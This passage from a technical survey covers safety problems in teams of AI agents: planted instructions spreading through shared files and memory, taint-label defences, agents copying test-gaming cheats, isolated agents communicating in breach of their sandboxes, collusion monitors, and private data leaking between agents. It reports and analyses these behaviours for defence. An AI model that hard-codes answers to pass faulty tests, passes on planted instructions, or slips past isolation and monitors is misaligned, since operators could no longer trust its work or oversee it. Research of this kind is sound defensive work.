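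The model's prediction also depends on how $s$ is measured. The AgentWorm success rate counts only trials in which the attacker's action runs, but an agent can pass on planted text without running the action. With command restrictions, the measured success rate was zero, so using it as $s$ would predict no outbreak. Restricted agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, and with $s$ set to 70%, the formula would give about 97% of agents infected at the slower cleaning rate.

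The model probably underestimates how useful cleaning could be, because it treats a cleaned agent as being as vulnerable as before. If the operator also turns on the sandbox or seals the settings, that agent will play little part in any further spread.

Cleaning infected agents also leaves the documents they have written in place. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Some chains of infection stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed when someone's assistant read an old file. Resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end the outbreak, because the next infected document it reads can infect it again. Operators also have to find and quarantine the documents, and can sensibly start with the most widely shared ones.

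### Blocking the path back to the model

Zha and Wang (May 2026) try to stop the spread before cleanup is needed. Their defence builds on information-flow control, with taint labels that stay attached to stored files. It uses these labels to limit when untrusted text can return to the model and what the agent can do afterwards.

One defence distinguishes two ways of reading a file. In an exposed read, the file's contents reach the model or something else that can act on them. In an opaque read, an ordinary program examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as "valid" or an error code. Opaque reads are always safe to allow because a planted instruction can't reach the model through them.

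A high-risk action is any action that could store, carry out or pass on planted text, such as changing settings or trusted memory, running shell commands or sending messages to other agents. The defence has four parts.

**Sealed configuration.** The agent can't change the files that define its identity, policies and core rules while it is running. An administrator updates them through a separate, trusted process. This protects the settings that AgentWorm attacked, but it can't protect everything. Zha and Wang examined three frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could store text that later returns to its model. Only 5 fed the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The other 26 fed the part of the context that carries the current task, and the agent has to keep writing to many of them to do its job.

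**No exposed reading of tainted files with full powers.** The agent can write to its working files, but the harness won't show the model a tainted file while the agent is able to take high-risk actions:

$$\text{Tainted}(f)\wedge R^{\uparrow}(f)\wedge \text{HighCap}\Rightarrow \text{deny}$$

Here $f$ is a file, $R^{\uparrow}(f)$ is an exposed read of it, and HighCap means the agent's high-risk powers are active. In the travel example, the agent could save notes from a hotel's web page, but it couldn't read them back while it could email other agents.

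**Typed memory.** New memories go into a holding area that the harness doesn't load automatically. The harness moves a candidate memory $c$ into trusted memory only if it meets five conditions:

$$\text{Promote}(c)\iff \text{Schema}(c)\wedge\text{Source}(c)\wedge\text{Scope}(c)\wedge \text{Auth}(c)\le A_{\max}\wedge \text{TTL}(c)\le T_{\max}$$

The model can propose a memory but can't approve it. The memory must fit a fixed format, come from an allowed source and apply to an allowed range of tasks. Its authority, $\text{Auth}(c)$, must not exceed $A_{\max}$, and its lifetime, $\text{TTL}(c)$, must not exceed $T_{\max}$.

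"Seat preference: aisle" could pass this test, but a free-form instruction to add some text to every future summary would not fit the format. A false fact might still get through if its source were allowed, such as a hotel preference the employee never expressed. That could lead to a bad booking, but the entry couldn't include an instruction to spread it. The agent also loses the flexible notes that make long-term memory useful, a trade-off Zha and Wang accept deliberately.

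**Reduced powers after untrusted reading.** An agent often has to read untrusted email, web pages and messages. The harness allows this, but then marks the agent's current context as contaminated and blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The agent can still summarise, classify, analyse and write ordinary files, which are labelled as tainted. Its full powers return only after a context reset or a check by something outside the model.

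### What the proof covers

Zha and Wang prove that their defence prevents planted text from completing a three-step attack. An agent first writes the tainted text to a file. An exposed read later returns that text to a model, and the model's agent then takes a high-risk action. The steps can be weeks apart, and the theorem covers text that passes through any number of agents and files.

The proof covers the two ways planted text can reach a model. If the text comes from a file that already holds tainted text, the harness refuses the read, so the chain stops before the model sees it. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, the harness has no earlier write to detect, so it allows the read. But it marks the context as contaminated and blocks the high-risk action that would have come next.

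An attacker might try to avoid both cases by having the agent rewrite the text or copy it through several files. To prevent this, the harness applies a taint label to everything the agent writes after reading untrusted content. Any attempt to read a copy then falls under one of the same two cases.

The rule on tainted files applies only while high-risk powers are active, a detail the proof covers only briefly. An agent with reduced powers may therefore read such a file. The proof holds because reading the file also leaves the agent's context contaminated, and the agent still can't take the high-risk action.

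The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the harness:

- It controls every exposed read and every high-risk action. One route it doesn't monitor, such as an unrestricted shell command, would be enough to break the guarantee.
- Its labels survive restarts and stay with a file even if someone renames or moves it.
- It can tell a verified clean file from one that came from outside.
- Only a mechanism outside the model can remove a label.
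- Everything a contaminated agent produces gets a label, whether or not the planted text influenced it.

The last assumption addresses Yang and colleagues' warning that a model can strip ordinary labels from text by paraphrasing it. They propose a tamper-proof record of where all data came from. Zha and Wang's harness labels the agent's output whatever it contains, so it doesn't have to recognise a paraphrase. But the labels also have to stay attached when text passes between agents. In the job-applicant example that Peters-Gill's team built, a label disappeared when one agent included untrusted text in a request to another.

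Human approval also limits the guarantee. The design lets a person approve a high-risk action after an agent has read untrusted content, but the proof covers only the case in which the harness denies the action. If an employee approves a message without noticing that it carries a planted instruction, the instruction can still spread.

The biggest practical question is how much useful work agents can still do if messages from other agents count as untrusted and sending a message to another agent counts as high-risk. Once the expenses agent has read a note from the travel agent, it can't reply without approval until something resets its context or clears the label. Label creep is worst in teams of agents because they do little besides read and answer messages. Separating instructions from data, or returning only values in a fixed format, might reduce the problem, but each such exception needs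 its own check.

The evidence on this is thin. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks. They report that it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated and didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they give no number of trials and no task success rates. They also postponed their measurements of the delay it adds until the affected developers have had time to respond. The proof is a good reason to build a harness this way, but a deployer would have to measure how much the defence slows or disrupts their own tasks before adopting it.

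### Screening memories without taint labels

Most harnesses don't have these labels, but they can still check a memory before storing it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an existing classifier that judges whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the study's main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions (17%). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

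The classifier would annoy users if it rejected legitimate memories such as "always book me an aisle seat", which is an instruction but also something an assistant should remember. The harness could ask the user about flagged memories instead of discarding them. The perfect detection rate is likely to fall against attackers who know about the classifier, because the researchers had not designed their attack to evade it.

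A list of permitted outside sites is a useful second barrier. The main attack needed assistants to contact a service run by the attacker, and 96% to 100% of infected assistants sent it documents they had written. Such a list would have blocked both the leak and the spread through that service. It would not have blocked a weaker version of the attack, in which the assistants carried the instruction from memory alone, so the harness would still need to screen their memory.

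## Stopping cheating from spreading between agents

Taint labels and memory screening are meant to stop text planted by an attacker, but bad behaviour can also spread when nobody has planted anything. Suppose a company's travel-planning agents file trip budgets, and an automatic check accepts any budget under €1,000. One agent gets under the limit by leaving out the airport transfers, and another reads the accepted budget and does the same. Both budgets came from the company's own agents, and neither contains an instruction for a filter to find.

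Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how it spreads, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design and planned analysis of each one before running it. The agent total counts each agent once for every round it played, and about 80% of it comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

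### What the study counts as cheating

Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

Agents could stay honest by reporting the faulty test, or by handing in a correct solution and letting that test fail. A cheating agent passed the faulty test by breaking the rules, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. A program flagged suspicious submissions, which language models then checked without knowing which condition the agent had been in.

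In most of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work.

### What makes agents copy a cheat

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

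Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from live teams, where Vaid did not control which agents saw a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make every agent on a team more likely to cheat even if none of them copied another.

The causal evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record and varied its contents:

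| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Testing only first attempts can make one company's models look immune to cheating spread by other agents when they aren't. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then gave the small models' code to other models as reference material. With ten such references, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed a task and could try again with feedback from the tests, it cheated about 25% of the time.

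Some evidence also comes from outside programming. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models a purchasing job with an environmental rule that made the permitted suppliers nearly twice as expensive. Information about how other agents had fared, such as whether one had escaped an audit, was among the pressures that led to many violations.

### Why rejecting the cheat is not enough

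Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted", so approval itself encourages cheating. But most agents still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. This rate was much lower than after an accepted cheat, but well above the 7% for agents working alone in a separate experiment.

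Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record shows agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat shows that it isn't allowed, but the code still shows how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them. Vaid leaves this for future research.

### Carry-over to new tasks

Agents that saw an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next task. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. Vaid controlled which record each agent saw first, so this difference is causal.

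When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting a new session for each task may therefore prevent most of the carry-over, and it has little downside if the tasks are unrelated.

### Spread through large networks

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. In networks where these honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

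Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This doesn't establish that one agent caused another to cheat, because neighbours may have cheated for a shared reason, such as seeing honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

The effect of warnings is better established, because Vaid chose which networks had them. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

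### When honest work can't pass

These rates come from an unusually hard situation, since no honest solution could pass. Hu and colleagues derived a formula that indicates how much this matters. They consider a chain in which each agent sees $k$ passing submissions from the agent before it. Let $u_0$ be the chance that an agent solves the task honestly when none of those submissions is a cheat, and $\theta_1$ the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is. While cheats are rare, their share of passing submissions is multiplied at each step by about

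$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Cheating spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five submissions and have a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If they can solve 80% of tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.6 and cheating fades. If they can solve only 25%, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and cheating doubles at each step. In Vaid's tasks $u_0$ was essentially zero, so cheating could spread even if agents had only a slight tendency to copy it.

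The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this pattern. Across all their tasks, honest solutions diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had left, and increased in one. A deployer can therefore reduce the risk by removing broken tests and impossible tasks. It also helps to admit that a test is faulty. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that the fault was known, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

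### Graders that don't accept the shortcut

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't see and so can't tailor their code to pass. The label experiments support this, but none of them tried hidden tests as a defence.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of code review. Asking an agent to check its own code reduced cheating for every model, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewer models blocked most cheats before delivery. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests, so a deployer should hide that result from them. The reviewers that caught nearly every cheat also rejected some genuine solutions.

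Warnings also work better before the record has accepted a cheat. After a chat warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. In teams where one member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These results suggest delaying acceptance until other agents have had time to object. The warning also has to be where agents will take notice of it, because a note in the record beside the code had almost no effect.

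### Limiting what agents see of each other's work

The planted-record experiments suggest that hiding graded work from agents would prevent much of the spread, because an agent can't copy a cheat it never sees. Nobody has tested this policy in a working team. Hiding only the labels would do little, since 74 of 84 agents still copied an unlabelled cheat when they knew that passing code was accepted.

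Showing each agent fewer submissions should also help by lowering $k$ in the formula. But the benefit may be smaller than the formula implies, because one cheat among two examples may be more persuasive than one among ten, which would raise $\theta_1$.

How much isolating agents reduces their output depends on how much they rely on one another, and the loss may be small for work that divides neatly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts both searched, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

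Restricting communication does more harm when agents share resources or each hold part of the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents with no way to coordinate flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In another, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These agents were free to talk and still shared too little, so restricting their communication would probably make such decisions worse.

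Cutting off communication would also cut off the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's networks. As a compromise, agents could exchange facts, requests and warnings freely, but share finished solutions and their grades only after these pass a trusted check. This is only a proposal, and a team writing software together would still need to see one another's code.

### Verifying that isolated agents are isolated

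Some agents have no reason to communicate, such as those taking the same test separately, but putting them in separate sandboxes may not keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating.

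Isolation therefore needs testing, and the tests have to cover every service the agents share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes plans to use its models to test isolation continuously with simulated attacks, but gives no results yet. OpenAI also says that communication between agents isn't a problem in itself, since it deploys agents that work together on the same task. The deployer has to specify which agents may communicate, and about what, before anyone can check whether the limits hold.

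Even perfect isolation won't stop agents from independently finding the same shortcut. Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name.

### Monitoring groups as well as individuals

A monitor that reads one agent's work at a time can catch a cheat but may not detect that the same cheat is becoming common. Anderson argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each member has. A monitor that covers the whole group could track how many agents exploit the same test and whether that number is rising. Searching for copied text wouldn't be enough, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code.

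No one has tested such a monitor on spreading cheating. The nearest evidence concerns collusion, in which agents secretly coordinate. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, combined readings of several models' internal activity into a score for the whole group. They trained their detectors on committee discussions, then tested them on blackjack games in which some players secretly signalled to each other. For each of four models, the best method separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games when it read the transcripts with a few examples from the committee discussions.

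The detectors worked less well on collusion that agents began without instructions, which is closer to how cheating spreads. They also need access to a model's internals, so a company that uses another firm's model through an API can't use them. *Colosseum* (2026) doesn't need this access. It examines the agents' conversations and measures how far their results fall short of the best the group could have achieved.

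Any group monitor should also be tested on innocent groups that resemble guilty ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that are told to collude but refuse. An equivalent test for cheating would include a team that shares a legitimate solution, because this also makes many agents' work look alike.

Proposals for what monitors should do go further than the evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests separate overseer agents that have no stake in the task's reward and can slow other agents down or call in a person. Anderson recommends building monitors on a different model family from the agents they watch, so that both are less likely to fail in the same way.

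Someone also has to act on the alerts. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the communication was. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

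## Keeping private data from leaking between agents

Private data can spread inside a team of agents even if nothing improper leaves it. Suppose the travel agent hands the hotel booking to a second agent and includes the employee's whole profile. The second agent now has a passport number it doesn't need. The hotel receives only a name and two dates, so anyone who checks the booking will find nothing wrong. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks and found that most leaks occurred on steps where the agent did its job but shared more than the recipients were allowed to know.

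### Where data can leak

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy in teams of agents, list seven channels that can carry private data:

- the final output to the user
- messages between agents
- the parameters of tool calls
- the results that tools return
- shared memory
- logs, which often include the model's written reasoning
- files that the agents produce

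A single agent can already leak private data through its tool calls, logs and files. Dividing the work among several agents adds messages and often shared memory, because an agent that takes over part of a task needs to be given the context. The easiest way to do that is to forward everything, and the receiving agent can then repeat the data in its own tool calls, logs and files.

Even a single agent leaks a lot of private data through the parameters it passes to tools. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. *ToolMinimize* (2026) counted an average of 5.88 sensitive items in each tool call, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary. Some travel queries included medical details.

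Private data leaked into logs even more often than into tool calls, because an agent may mention a fact in its reasoning and then decide not to send it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data appeared in the logs in 85% of scenarios and in tool parameters in 74%.

### Oversharing and harm

Confidentiality means keeping data from people who have no right to it, while data minimisation means giving even trusted parties only the data their task needs. Sending a patient's full medical record to a clinic's billing clerk breaks data minimisation, even if the clerk is trustworthy. Information-flow control labels can enforce either rule once someone has decided who needs what.

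El Yagoubi and colleagues measure data minimisation. They count a leak whenever a private field that the task doesn't require appears in a channel, even if both agents belong to the same organisation. Such a leak exposes data inside the system, but harm outside it requires a further step, such as a compromised tool stealing the data, an outsider reading the logs or a later agent copying the data into an email. The benchmark measures how often such a step could do damage and doesn't count actual victims.

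Exposure may still be a legal problem by itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health privacy law HIPAA both limit how much personal data an organisation uses internally. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that how these laws apply to messages between agents is an open question.

### What the AgentLeak benchmark found

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs three. Half of the scenarios involve no attack. The researchers used five models that are old by now: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, and both the full and mini versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model did each task once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs:

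| Channel | Single agent: runs with a leak | Coordinator and worker: runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With all five models, messages leaked private data more often than final outputs did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least, with rates of 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final outputs, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large.

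Output leaks may have dropped because the coordinator received a more structured version of the task, which could have made its answers shorter, rather than because the work was divided. The rise in total leaks is also hard to interpret, because it compares three channels with one. A single agent also has tool calls and logs, which the main test didn't count.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) examined data flows within single agents. It tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, as assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and files in 62 scenarios. The final output leaked data in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but data flowed inappropriately at some stage in 82% to 94%. Most of these flows started when the user included too much information in the request or a tool returned too much. Checking only final outputs therefore misses many inappropriate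 flows, with or without a second agent.

The abstract of AgentLeak puts the amount missed at 41.7% of violations, which is too low. That figure is the share of all runs in which the output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. Only 68.9% of runs had any leak, so the share of leaking runs that an output check would miss is

$$\frac{41.7\%}{68.9\%} \approx 60\%$$

The paper also overstates the effect of attacks. In attack-free tests of four agent frameworks, private data leaked through messages in 28% to 35% of runs, compared with 68.8% in the main benchmark. The paper attributes this gap to the main benchmark's attacks, but that benchmark's leak rate was 69.3% without attacks, 70.6% with weak attacks and 66.3% with strong ones.

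The lower rates came from a smaller set of integration tests, so they more likely reflect a difference in the tasks or the set-up, though the researchers didn't test for this. A deployer can't tell from these results whether an ordinary system would leak in a third of its runs or in two thirds. The results show more clearly that a defence that only detects attacks would not stop most of these leaks.

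### Newer models and separated data

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 90 of the 265 scenarios in its benchmark, which covers workplace tasks such as scheduling a meeting or planning a hospital discharge. It compared one agent that held everyone's data with teams that had one agent per employee. In some teams all messages went through a coordinator, and in others the agents wrote to one another directly. Every agent had instructions to protect privacy.

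The table gives the share of facts that the task didn't call for but that appeared in a message or in the summary used to make the decision. A fact counts if it leaked in any of three runs:

| Model | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team with direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
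| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 16.1% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 19.7% |

Dividing the work between agents reduced leaks here because each agent could see only its own user's information and had to ask for the rest. Part of the reduction came from agents sharing less of everything, including facts the task needed. Fable 5.1 solved 83.3% of tasks as a single agent and about 71% in a team, with either a coordinator or direct messages. GPT-6 Astra solved 76.3% as a single agent, 33.7% with a coordinator and 41.9% with direct messages.

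Newer models still leak more through messages than through the summary. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a coordinator, 15.9% of the unneeded facts appeared in messages and 8.0% in the summary. With direct messages, the figures were 9.0% and 4.4%.

Shared memory cut the number of messages in GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinated team by more than half and raised the share of needed facts the team gathered from 58.9% to 66.4%. But it also raised the share of restricted facts that reached a place where the wrong user's agent could read them, from 11.0% to 34.8%. When each agent had a private memory, that share was 10.1%. Deployers should therefore give agents private memories by default and move facts into a shared store only after a check.

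### Stars, chains and fully connected teams

Adding agents to a team may not increase the number of runs that leak, but it does change who receives the data. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios in several arrangements. They gave the added agents no permission to see the private data, then counted how often it reached them in runs without an attack:

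| Arrangement | Runs in which data reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator with one worker | 0% (no added agents) |
| Star: coordinator with six workers | 35.3% |
| Fully connected: 4, 7 or 10 agents | 45.6%, 44.1%, 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy of seven agents | 49.9% |

The share of runs with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all arrangements and attack levels. In the fully connected teams, the number of agents made almost no difference.

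These results come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and one framework, LangGraph. The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement. Data reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of runs with GPT-5-mini and in 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The framework also affects how far data spreads. In AutoGen, data reached an added agent in 24.7% of runs in the hierarchy and up to 37.5% in the fully connected teams, whereas in LangGraph the hierarchy leaked more. An AutoGen agent has to repeat a fact in each new message for it to travel further. Data therefore reached an added agent in only 2.8% of AutoGen runs when all of them were at least two steps from the source, compared with 34.0% when at least one was adjacent. Distance did not protect data this way in LangGraph, probably because it keeps a shared state that later agents can read.

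Distance between agents can also help protect data from an agent that is trying to obtain it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent private records and had a second agent ask for information under the pretext of needing it for the task. In teams of six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the second agent recovered 25.3% of the private items when the team was fully connected and 13.0% when it was arranged in a chain. In one chain, the second agent recovered 21.8% when next to the agent holding the records and 1.3% when at the far end. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar but weaker pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini leaked too little to rank the arrangements reliably.

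A deployer can therefore reduce leaks somewhat by keeping agents that contact outsiders several steps away from agents that hold sensitive records. But this doesn't help if the framework forwards the full history at each step, so the deployer should check what the last agent in the chain receives.

### Filters on outputs and on messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested common defences on a smaller set of scenarios without attacks:

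| Defence | Leaks in final outputs | Leaks in messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The output filter removed 98% of output leaks and no internal leaks, because it doesn't check messages between agents. An organisation that relies on such a filter could pass every output check while its agents keep exchanging full records.

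The researchers then built a prototype that filters messages and memory writes. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required agents to share some of the data. The prototype had a list of each scenario's private fields and which of them each channel could carry, so the result shows what a filter can do with a complete policy. Task success was lower, between 35% and 65%, in 50 other scenarios where stricter rules barred agents from sharing any sensitive data.

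### Why pattern matching misses most leaks

Many filters look for fixed patterns, such as Social Security numbers, or for exact values from a record, but agents often put the same information in their own words. For example, a filter that searches for a diagnosis code will miss "she's being treated for diabetes".

Searching for exact text can miss leaks that a language model would catch, because agents can paraphrase private data. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted only 226 leaks by type, but 82% of them were paraphrases. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test on 1,000 labelled passages, where exact markers and patterns found 18% of the leaks and adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93.4%. Ngong and colleagues saw a similar gap with GPT-4.1, where a keyword search found violations in 61% of scenarios and a model judge found them in 92%.

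How much a filter misses depends on the type of data. Before tuning, the pattern and name detectors that Ogundoyin and Ikram built caught 85.0% of values such as names and addresses and 65.1% of formatted identifiers. They caught only 36.0% of facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. A model judge found 39 of 40 sampled leaks of this kind. But it is slower than a pattern search and has to read the private data, so the deployer also has to protect the judge and its logs.

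### Checking who will receive the data

Redacting every private value breaks tasks in which an agent legitimately needs one. Ogundoyin and Ikram propose a filter, RECONS, that detects each private value and checks whether the recipient may have it. If not, RECONS changes the value, for example by replacing an account number with a different one in the same format, a name with a consistent pseudonym, or a diagnosis with vaguer wording.

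They compared it with Presidio, an open tool that detects fixed types of personal data, and with a filter that redacts everything it detects:

| Filter | Restricted values that still got through | Permitted values that still arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redact everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

RECONS stopped about as much leakage as full redaction and did far less damage to permitted data. The 94.1% figure comes from only 303 values in 10 of the 405 test scenarios, so it could be quite different in other work. Nearly all the remaining leaks (95.5%) were values that the filter never detected, so a more precise policy would have helped very little. RECONS can identify the recipient only for messages and memory reads, so it must apply one rule to everyone for tool calls, logs and files.

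A filter that judges one message at a time can approve a fact that later contributes to a leak. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling service that may properly receive the details of a medical appointment. Combined with what the service already holds, those details could reveal the patient's condition, which might then reach a compromised agent that sends notifications.

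Their system examines the planned workflow before it releases a fact. A model judges whether each agent further along may receive it, given what that agent already knows. The tests covered 144 cases with four working agents, at least one of them compromised. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge:

| Check | Improper disclosures per run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
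| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| First recipient only | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Each transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Whole path, removing the fact where it has to stop | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Whole path, withholding the fact if any later agent may not have it | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Checking the whole path clearly works better than checking each step, and the version that removes a fact partway barely reduces accuracy. The strictest version's accuracy depends heavily on the judge. When Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% without protection to 62.2%. The judge used about 133,000 to 145,000 tokens on average, which would be expensive for a routine booking. The method also assumes a fixed workflow, so an agent that changes its plan midway would need a new check.

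Wu and colleagues found similar results for chains, trees and branching workflows. A deployer who checks the whole path can probably choose the arrangement that suits the work.

### A disclosure policy for a clinic

All of these filters need a policy that specifies who may receive which field, and the policy should also specify in what form. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, leaked 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact. For example, an agent might share "Avi has an oncology appointment from 10 to 11" when the task requires only that Avi is busy.

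In one set of tasks, warning the model that private details were sensitive barely reduced leaks, from 18.0% to 16.5%. Supplying a version without those details reduced them to 4.9%, but someone has to write that version or program the system to produce it.

Suppose a clinic uses three agents to book follow-up visits. A scheduling agent finds a time, an insurance agent confirms that the patient is covered, and a reminder agent sends a text message. An invented policy for them might look like this, with the permitted wording in quotation marks:

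| Field | Scheduling agent | Insurance agent | Reminder agent | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name | Yes | Yes | First name | No |
| Phone number | No | No | Yes | No |
| Availability | "Thursday after 3 p.m." | No | No | No |
| Reason for visit | "30 minutes, within two weeks" | Billing code | No | No |
| Department | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mobility needs | "Step-free room" | No | No | No |
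| Insurance number | No | Yes | No | No |
| Appointment time | Yes | Date only | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | No | No | No | No |

The scheduling agent needs to know how long the visit will take and how soon it should happen, but not what is wrong with the patient. An ordinary program can derive the length and urgency from the doctor's order and pass them to the agent in place of the reason for the visit. The agent never receives the diagnosis, so it can't leak it in any wording.

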